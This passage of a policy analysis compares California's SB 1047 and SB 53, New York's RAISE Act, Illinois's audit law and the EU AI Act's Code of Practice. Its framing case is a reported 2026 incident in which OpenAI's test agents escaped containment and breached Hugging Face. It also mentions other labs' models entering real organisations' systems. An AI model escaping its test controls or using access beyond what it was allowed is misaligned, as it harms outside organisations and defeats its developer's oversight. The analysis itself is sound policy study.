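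### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the breach

Wiener told Mission Local in September that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, because it had several triggers for a report. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the bill's text mostly supports him.

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to report any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways, two of which fit the facts. The first was a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which fits because OpenAI had asked for hacking only inside the test. The second was a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", which describes the escape well. Neither required deception or injury, and the reporting duty had no exception for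 tests.

Wiener is probably right about the report, although OpenAI could have argued that a break-in with little lasting damage did not increase the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a $500 million loss. But models that together attack a company without their developer noticing could plausibly cause much larger losses. SB 1047 also required a report once the developer had grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, so the developer could not wait for certainty.

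The view that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach has less support. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that the bill would have required companies to take additional measures against loss of control. Some of its duties began before training, including cybersecurity and reasonable care against critical harm. But the duty to assess a model before using it, and the ban on using one that posed an unreasonable risk, did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". The attorney general could have argued that a hacking test with the filters off and weak containment was not reasonable, but only after the attack had happened.

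Eight California representatives wrote to Newsom in 2024 to oppose SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Most declined to comment or did not reply when Mission Local asked about the breach, but Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets. Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level. He blames the breach on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching a goal, and wants an AI safety institute with power over that method. The breach weakens the claim that the danger was hypothetical much more than it weakens his argument for federal regulation, but that argument leaves open what California should do while no comprehensive federal law exists.

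### How the public learned of it

The public learned of the breach because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it. OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement led to others. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Meta also disclosed an incident. Snow told the hearing that all this information came from voluntary disclosure rather than any legal duty to report. The voluntary disclosures were incomplete. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

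OpenAI's witness told the hearing that the company was not assessing its own conduct, because METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit AI safety research groups, were conducting independent reviews. Much of what is known about how the agents worked together comes from their report in late August. But OpenAI limited the review to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Mission Local reported that, at OpenAI's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The review therefore could not establish whether OpenAI had acted responsibly.

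A mandatory report under SB 53 would have revealed much less. It has to contain only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. It would also have stayed confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that the companies' own disclosures were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

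### Investigations and a lawsuit

State attorneys general acted before it was clear whether a reporting law applied. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama opened its own investigation later that month. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* lists Arkansas, Texas and Utah among the coalition's members and reports that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. Republican officials were thus pursuing the same company as California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta.

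Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, as described in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests and of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents had escaped. He called the breach one of "80 known incidents". His office says it was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

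According to CBS News, the suit is for public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims apply to businesses of every kind and don't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. The most serious legal action against an AI developer over loss of control therefore seems to rely little on SB 53, the law California passed to address that danger. Bonta could also seek a fine under SB 53 if OpenAI broke its own safety framework.

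### Which omissions mattered

The most damaging cut to SB 53 was to incident reporting. When Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, his summary, published by the California State Senate, said companies would have to report events such as "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control". The Hugging Face breach would fit that description. The September amendments limited some categories of reportable incidents to events that cause actual harm.

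Even so, a broader definition would have added little to what the state knew about the July attack, because OpenAI announced the link to its own tests within days of finding it. It could have mattered more for the irregular activity in May and June. If OpenAI had been required to report that activity, officials might have had weeks to ask about its test environment. Whether SB 1047 would have required a report depends on how serious the activity was, which the METR and Redwood review did not cover.

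The loss of independent audits also mattered, mainly after the breach. An auditor under SB 1047 might not have finished the first yearly audit by July 2026, or noticed the flaw. But afterwards, an auditor with access to unredacted documents would have had to assess OpenAI's internal controls and its compliance with the law. METR and Redwood had agreed to leave much of that out. The audits that Wiener cut from SB 53 would have come too late, since they were not due until 2030.

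Without a statutory duty of care, Bonta has to argue from general law. SB 1047 would have let him compare OpenAI's precautions with those of its competitors and, if a violation had harmed property, seek a penalty based on the cost of training. He might still have lost, because he would have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Other provisions that SB 53 left out would have made little or no difference. A shutdown capability is of little use to a company that doesn't know its models are attacking someone, and OpenAI stopped the tests once it found out. The ban on releasing dangerous models would not have helped, because the agents escaped during testing. One of Anthropic's three incidents involved a model that the company did not class as frontier, so the computing threshold that SB 53 kept from SB 1047 would probably have excluded it under either bill.

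### Proposals to amend SB 53

Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the criticism of his veto ignored SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations for updating the law need to cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Snow said his office was evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

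In August OpenAI reversed its position and asked California for a stronger law, Constantin (2026) reported on the 24th in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Engadget writes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047.

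The attack was able to continue because OpenAI was not watching its models closely enough, and the company's proposal addresses that failure. But a duty to monitor models does not by itself require a company to tell the state what it finds. The passages Engadget quotes do not mention outside audits or liability.

Arnold and Llerena propose larger changes. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even if nobody has been harmed, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. Companies would also report regularly on unreleased models, and officials could demand further details. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could send a brief notice first and a full account later. Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to be able to adjust the categories, a power similar to the one that Wiener removed from SB 53 in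 September 2025.

By the start of October, Newsom had signed two bills on AI safeguards and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI had made its request about a week before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, and the legislature does not appear to have amended the definition of a critical safety incident since.

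## New York's RAISE Act

New York followed California in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Legislators had passed a much stricter bill than California's SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after they agreed to replace most of it with California's language. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back a few provisions that go further than SB 53. The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet of how companies comply.

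Accounts of the Act often contradict one another because they describe different versions. On 19 December 2025, Hochul signed the same text that had passed in June, although everyone involved had already agreed to replace it. The replacement became law on 27 March 2026.

### What the legislature passed

Gounardes introduced the Senate bill in March 2025. This first draft, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had much in common with SB 1047. It covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from serious crimes by a largely unsupervised model. The draft also required a yearly outside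 audit and protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. Fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's training costs for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones.

Lawmakers made the first cuts to the bill themselves. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, lists revised versions on 3 and 9 June and a final Senate vote on 12 June. By the second revision, lawmakers had removed the audit and the employee protections. They had also replaced the percentage-based maximum fines with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which lowered the ceiling for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on training. Finally, they had deleted a requirement that safety plans be clear enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them.

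The New York State Senate's reprint of 9 June kept the ban on release. It also required a large developer to publish a safety plan before deploying a model, put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer had 72 hours to report an incident that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls and a model acting without a user's request could all qualify, even if nobody had been hurt.

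The Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counts as an "unreasonable risk". This overstates the power, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court. But a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had little guidance on which risks were unreasonable, and could have been fined up to $10 million for a wrong judgment.

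### Which version required an audit

The printed bills show that the version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 and that Hochul signed in December requires a developer only to review its own safety plan each year. Some summaries say incorrectly that the signed Act requires an annual independent audit, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's alert from the month of the signing. The March 2025 draft did require an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents to check the company's compliance and internal controls, and it required the company to publish a redacted report. The 2026 amendment, like the signed Act, requires a yearly self-review and no audit.

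The law firm may have relied on the intermediate version of 3 June, because the firm describes developers sending audit reports to the state's homeland security division, which the March draft does not mention. The legislature had removed the audit requirement by 9 June, six months before Hochul proposed changes that weakened the bill in many ways.

### How chapter amendments work

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can veto it or negotiate "chapter amendments". With chapter amendments, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one containing the agreed changes, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The changes may range from technical corrections to removing much of what the legislature passed.

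New York's timetable for signing bills leaves little time for public debate. A governor has ten days, excluding Sundays, to act on a bill after receiving it, but an unwritten understanding extends the process, according to *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, a post urging readers to lobby Governor Hochul. The RAISE Act passed in June but did not reach her until 9 December. Her proposed changes became public that week, and she signed the bill on 19 December.

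The practice also meant that, on paper, New York banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for about a week. The signed text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, and Hochul signed its replacement eight days later.

### Hochul's proposal and the compromise

Hochul initially proposed replacing the entire bill with the text of SB 53, with minimal changes, as Lapowsky first reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* confirmed this with people who had seen the document, and added that AI companies had been urging New York to follow California more closely. A Bloomberg Government reporter who viewed the changes wrote in *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) that they would remove key provisions the industry opposed. MultiState reports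 that Hochul threatened a veto if the sponsors refused.

In her formal explanation, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul said the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but California's text solves the problem by letting each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so the state no longer sets a standard. Hochul also argued for uniformity, saying in her announcement of the signing, *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, that the law created a "unified benchmark" with California.

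New York's legislature voted in June, before California's SB 53 had become law. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September, it gave Hochul a finished alternative that the largest developers could accept, which made it easier to weaken New York's bill.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives the fullest account of the bargaining. Hochul at first treated her proposal as a best offer, but the sponsors could not accept such a large retreat. They won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, in place of California's 15 days, and it applies once a company has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. A company must also describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, whereas California asks how it "approaches" them. The sponsors also secured a new oversight office, funded by the developers, with authority to make rules.

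### The versions compared

The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the signed version.

| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with full duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Annual revenue above $500 million |
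| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered if training compute cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a model posing an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
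| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Incidents to report | Events showing increased risk | Events showing increased risk, and actual critical harm | Mostly events that have caused harm |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 5 per cent of training compute cost, then 15 per cent | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
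| Court order to stop a violation | Available | Available | Not mentioned |
| Registration | None | None | Every two years, with a fee |
| Power to make rules | None | None | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The change from computing costs to revenue matters most for well-funded newcomers. An AI company can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model while earning little revenue. City & State notes that the original test would also have covered developers in China, which tend to have lower revenue. Under the final text, as in California, a company with revenue below $500 million has only the basic duties, and the Act's fines do not apply to it.

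The final text defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the June version did. It lowers the casualty threshold and explicitly includes cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The definition affects what companies must assess and describe, but it no longer limits what they may release.

The 72-hour deadline is also a smaller victory than it appears, because the compromise restored the deadline but not the list of incidents. New York now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, under which most events count only if they have caused harm. The June text had the same two triggers that fit the Hugging Face breach under SB 1047, and it would have been in force since March 2026 if Hochul and the legislature had not changed it. OpenAI would then probably have had to report the breach, and perhaps the irregular activity it detected in May. This assumes that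 the law, which covered only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, applied to tests carried out elsewhere.

### Registration and the new office

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. This registration is the closest New York came to the licensing that Altman requested in 2023, but the Act sets no safety test for it and gives the office no express power to refuse it.

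After a hearing, a company that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, can be fined $1,000 a day. Over a year this comes to $365,000, or less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The office must also publish a list of registered developers, so the public could at least see if a company was missing from it.

The New York office's power to make rules is more important, since California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Under the closing sections of the New York State Senate's Assembly version, the New York office can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider new reporting or publication requirements, including what a company must disclose after an incident. It could therefore ask for much more information without another vote. It probably could not restore the ban on release or require outside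 audits, since neither is a reporting requirement.

The office also has more control over the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, because a developer needs its agreement to submit them on any schedule other than quarterly. In California, the developer only has to give notice of a different schedule.

### Preparations for 2027

Hochul announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), she intended it to coordinate the state's work on online safety and digital technology, so it will divide its time between frontier models and other matters such as social media and algorithmic pricing. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services.

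Hochul did not name a deputy director for the RAISE Act until September, when she chose Marc Gilman. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that he was DIGIT's first full-time hire. Financial Services staff with experience in cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the Act, and Hochul promised more appointments in the following weeks and months.

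The state opened its registration portal in November. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register by 1 January. A spokesperson would not explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The department has issued guidance on the internal-use summaries, which are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If the first summaries cover January to March 2027, DIGIT will receive them by the end of April. The public will wait longer for information, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the office's first annual report is not due until 2028.

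DIGIT will receive the reports, but only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines. Attorney General Letitia James began preparing before the Act took effect. In September she asked workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal, as described in Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, so anyone who responds must rely on other laws if their employer retaliates.

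On 17 November James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and other AI laws. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) places it in her office's Economic Justice Division and says it will also give technical help to other investigations. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, though Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that James was still recruiting its lawyers in late November. A specialist team matters because enforcing a law of this kind requires reading a company's framework closely enough to notice when the company breaks it.

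The Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University may do some of that work. The state university system, SUNY (2026), announced the centre in January with $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate, and $25 million from the state. Hochul launched it alongside the portal. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks.

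The centre could supply some of the expertise that an auditor would have brought, but not the same access, because the Act does not require developers to show the centre unreleased models or internal records. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post calling for mandatory independent assessments, makes a similar complaint about the whole Act, which lets developers decide almost entirely what role outside assessors play.

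Hochul has shown interest in a 2023 demand that even the first RAISE draft omitted. In September she said her government was studying "kill switches" that would isolate or shut down an out-of-control advanced model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). This is a notable change for a governor who had removed the ban on dangerous releases nine months earlier, though the idea is still only under study.

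### The strongest law or a watered-down one

After the signing, Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". In Hochul's announcement, Bores called it the strongest AI transparency law, a narrower claim. City & State's headline called the rules "watered down", and The American Prospect had earlier criticised Hochul's proposal for turning a binding safety "protocol" into a "framework" that described a company's general approach.

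The sponsors were comparing the Act with SB 53, the only similar state law at the time, and on most points they were right. New York has a shorter deadline, higher maximum fines for repeated violations, mandatory registration and an office that can make rules. But California protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and New York does not, which is a serious gap in a law that depends on companies describing their own conduct truthfully. Bores's version of the claim is therefore easier to defend than Gounardes's, though even the disclosure duties differ little. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two states require identical frameworks and model reports. The words "in detail" may still matter if a company argues in its defense, as OpenAI did in California, that its framework was ambiguous.

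The comparison with the June text is a more useful measure of safety advocates' influence, and on that comparison the critics are right. Hochul's changes removed the only provision that could have kept a dangerous model off the market, cut the fines by 90% and narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Of the demands made in 2023, only incident reporting remains as a specific duty, as in SB 53.

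The RAISE Act also adds less than a second state law might suggest, because the largest developers already had to publish a framework under SB 53. Its main practical effect may be to speed up incident reporting. Both states define a critical incident the same way, so a developer covered by both laws will have to report one to New York within 72 hours, even if California allows more time. DIGIT may then pass the report to other governments.

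Bores argued that the compromise had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". The additions on reporting and oversight support his claim, but New York's law goes no further than California's on outside checks. Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that requires independent audits and takes effect on the same day as New York's.

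## Illinois's SB 315 and mandatory outside audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that this made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Wiener had cut the same requirement from SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and New York's legislators had dropped theirs before the final vote. The requirement stayed in the Illinois bill through negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies endorsed the bill.

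### What the law requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers, which it defines much as California and New York do, to have an outside auditor check every year whether they have complied with Section 10. That section's rules on safety frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal use and misleading statements are much the same as SB 53's. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit covers them only as far as the company's own framework does.

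The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. The company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act.

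In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

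A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. An unfavourable report carries no penalty of its own, and the company does not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. But a company that breaks its own framework also commits a violation, and the attorney general could use the report as evidence to sue.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. That year, large developers must register with the state, and all frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours and comply with the whistleblower protections. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act sets no deadline for completing the first audit, so the first published report may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

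### How legislators wrote the audit clause

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill was filed in January 2025 and served as a placeholder until 11 May 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen proposed replacing its whole text. The Senate passed the new version on 21 May by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0.

Edly-Allen had started the year with different bills. One, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), closely resembled SB 53 and even included a public computing resource, called ILCompute. Its synopsis does not mention an audit. Another, SB 3261, also required child protection plans from large chatbot providers, according to LegiList's *SB 3261* (2026). The newsletter Transformer, quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), treats SB 3261 as the origin of SB 315.

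Anthropic supported the House version of that broader plan, sponsored by Representative Daniel Didech. OpenAI first endorsed a much weaker bill, SB 3444, in April. That bill would have shielded AI companies from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. In May an OpenAI representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield, and OpenAI endorsed SB 315 instead.

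Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that both companies had hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. Edly-Allen told him that she had switched to SB 315 because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in the talks. The companies mainly wanted uniform state laws. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois to help set a "de facto" national standard. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The companies may have been willing to accept an audit requirement to get a third law that otherwise matched the first two.

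Most of SB 315 matches SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The framework, model reports and whistleblower protections follow SB 53, while the 72-hour deadline, registration scheme and maximum fines follow the RAISE Act. The wording of the audit clause is older than both laws. California's *SB 1047* would have required a developer "to annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit of compliance", and SB 315 uses almost the same words. Its drafters could have taken them from SB 1047 or from the first draft of the RAISE Act, which also had an audit clause.

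The clause changed considerably in the ten days before the Senate vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) contains the initial version.

| Point | Draft of 11 May | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the audit duty | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | Not specified | Demonstrated competence and experience of working with frontier safety experts |
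| Financial ties | No specific rule | Banned in both directions, and the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Faults to report | Any noncompliance that the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Security restrictions on the auditor | Not mentioned | Company may limit note-taking and copying, or require work on its premises |
| State's access to the report | Redactions only where federal law requires them | Redactions also for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security |
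| Publication | No deadline | Within 30 days, with a summary |
| Federal rules as a substitute | Can replace incident reporting, with no audit needed | Can replace the whole Act, but only if they require equivalent audits |

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the later amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a non-profit that supported the audits. The amendments made the auditor more independent and better qualified. They also let a company hide more of the report from the state, which is a serious loss because the attorney general has to decide whether to sue.

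### What an audit can find

Suppose one developer promises to have outside experts test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and to delay each release until the tests are complete. A second developer promises only that its staff will consider the risk and do what they think appropriate. If the first developer releases a model before the tests are complete, its auditor will probably have to report a deviation. The second developer could release a more dangerous model without any such tests and still pass its audit.

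This is because the auditor mostly checks a company's conduct against its own framework. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the arrangement to American securities law, since the state leaves the public largely to judge which models are good or bad. SB 53 already gives companies an incentive to promise less, and audits strengthen it because an auditor can find few violations of vague commitments.

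The Act's minimum requirements for frameworks concern their topics more than their quality. A framework must cover ten subjects, much as under SB 53. One is how the company incorporates national and international standards, so the company would at least have to explain its approach to any credible standard that appears later.

An audit can still uncover facts that can't be learned from public documents. The auditor can check whether the tests described in a system card took place, whether safeguards were switched on, and whether the executives nominally in charge of safety had real authority. Because the audit also covers the ban on false statements, the auditor can compare a company's public claims with its internal records. A company that lies in its framework or ignores it is much more likely to be caught than it would be under SB 53.

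OpenAI's disputes in 2026 show how much the required audits could change. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly by saying that its own framework was ambiguous. An auditor might have accepted that excuse, but would have had to take a position on whether the company had substantially complied. After the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research agreed to leave OpenAI's safeguards out of their review. An auditor under the Illinois law could not agree to leave out internal controls, because assessing them is part of the job. The auditor might still say little about whether the test environment was safe enough if OpenAI had made no promise about that in its framework.

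An audit against an outside standard could answer that question. SB 1047 would have come closer to requiring one, because its auditor would have had to check, among other provisions, a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois restored the audit but not the ban, so its auditor has a much easier test to apply, even though the two audit clauses are worded almost identically.

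Someone has to write an outside standard before auditors can apply it. Ninia Linero of TechNet, the trade group that had opposed SB 53, raised this point against the Illinois bill, telling a Senate committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. She was right about some tasks, such as deciding whether a deviation is material, but whether a company ran a test it promised is a question of fact. Her objection is also an argument for writing the missing standards, though an official standard could soon be out of date, or so low that every company meets it.

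### Independence, access and the supply of auditors

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor and can switch auditors the next year, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee does not depend on the findings. The Act does not define "financial interest". An accounting firm that resells a developer's models would seem to have one, but a firm that hopes to sell the developer other services might not. The arrangement is familiar, since companies also pay for their own financial audits. The Illinois report must at least name the staff involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

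The restrictions on access are easier to defend. An auditor's notes might reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, and a stolen copy could do real damage, so it makes sense to keep the most sensitive material on the company's premises. A company acting in bad faith could use the same restrictions to slow an audit badly. The auditor can respond by recording in the report what it was able to review, which the Act already requires.

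Opponents also doubted that enough competent auditors exist. Didech replied that House legal staff and a working group of lawmakers had found a growing number of small specialist firms, as well as large international accounting firms, able to do the work. The extra year before audits begin should help, as should the requirement of one audit per company rather than one per model. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models above the computing threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but far fewer companies will have trained them. Independence is probably the harder problem, because many people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for the companies that build them.

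### California's rules for auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, described its framework as voluntary in a California State Senate press release. The Government Operations Agency will oversee "independent verification organizations", which must have appropriate expertise. McNerney said the law carried out one of the main recommendations of the governor's working group. An earlier version of the bill would have gone further by creating a commission to write minimum standards for AI systems and a higher tier of "advanced safety standards", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.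 That commission could have supplied the outside standard that Illinois lacks.

AB 1405 concerns the auditors' own conduct. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* requires auditors who enrol to list any accreditations and describe their methods in enough detail for others to judge them. A California Legislature analysis of the 2025 version adds that auditors' employees could report violations without retaliation. That version applies to a "covered audit", meaning one that another state law already requires. SB 53 requires no audits, so frontier developers in California still do not have to use an auditor.

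The registry could still be useful in Illinois, which has no accreditation scheme. A developer there could choose an auditor enrolled in California and cite the enrolment as evidence of competence. If California's legislators restore the audit requirement under the next governor, as Wiener predicted, they will also have a list of auditors ready.

### Whether the weaker laws helped

Supporters of compromise can argue that Illinois proved them right. By 2026 the largest developers already had to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so mandatory audits only added an outside check. Legislators could copy most of the text from two laws that were in force or soon would be, and companies that wanted uniform rules had a reason to support a third. Some of the same advocates were also involved, including the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53.

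The audit clause, however, came from earlier bills that never became law in that form, and California and New York have not restored their own audits. Illinois lawmakers were also considering nearly four dozen AI bills that spring, so they might well have passed something without California's example. Most likely, the weaker laws made it easier to pass a bill in Illinois, and the earlier bills supplied the audit clause that made it worth passing.

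The clause may also matter outside Illinois. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer is likely to use much the same framework in all three states. If an auditor finds that a company has broken its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could read the published report and seek fines under their own laws. OpenAI released a framework designed for all three states on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. No auditor will check it under the Act before 2028, so Congress has more than a year to override the requirement before the first audit.

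## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and puts duties on anyone who releases a general-purpose AI model in Europe. It already binds the companies that face audits in Illinois, and Congress, which may yet override those audits, has no power over EU law. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet the Act's duties. The Code is more demanding than the American state laws in most respects, and the Act's fines are far larger, though the Commission could not impose any until August 2026.

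### How the Code relates to the AI Act

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through products built on those models. The harm can be to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

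Article 55, which the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes in full, requires the developer of such a model to:

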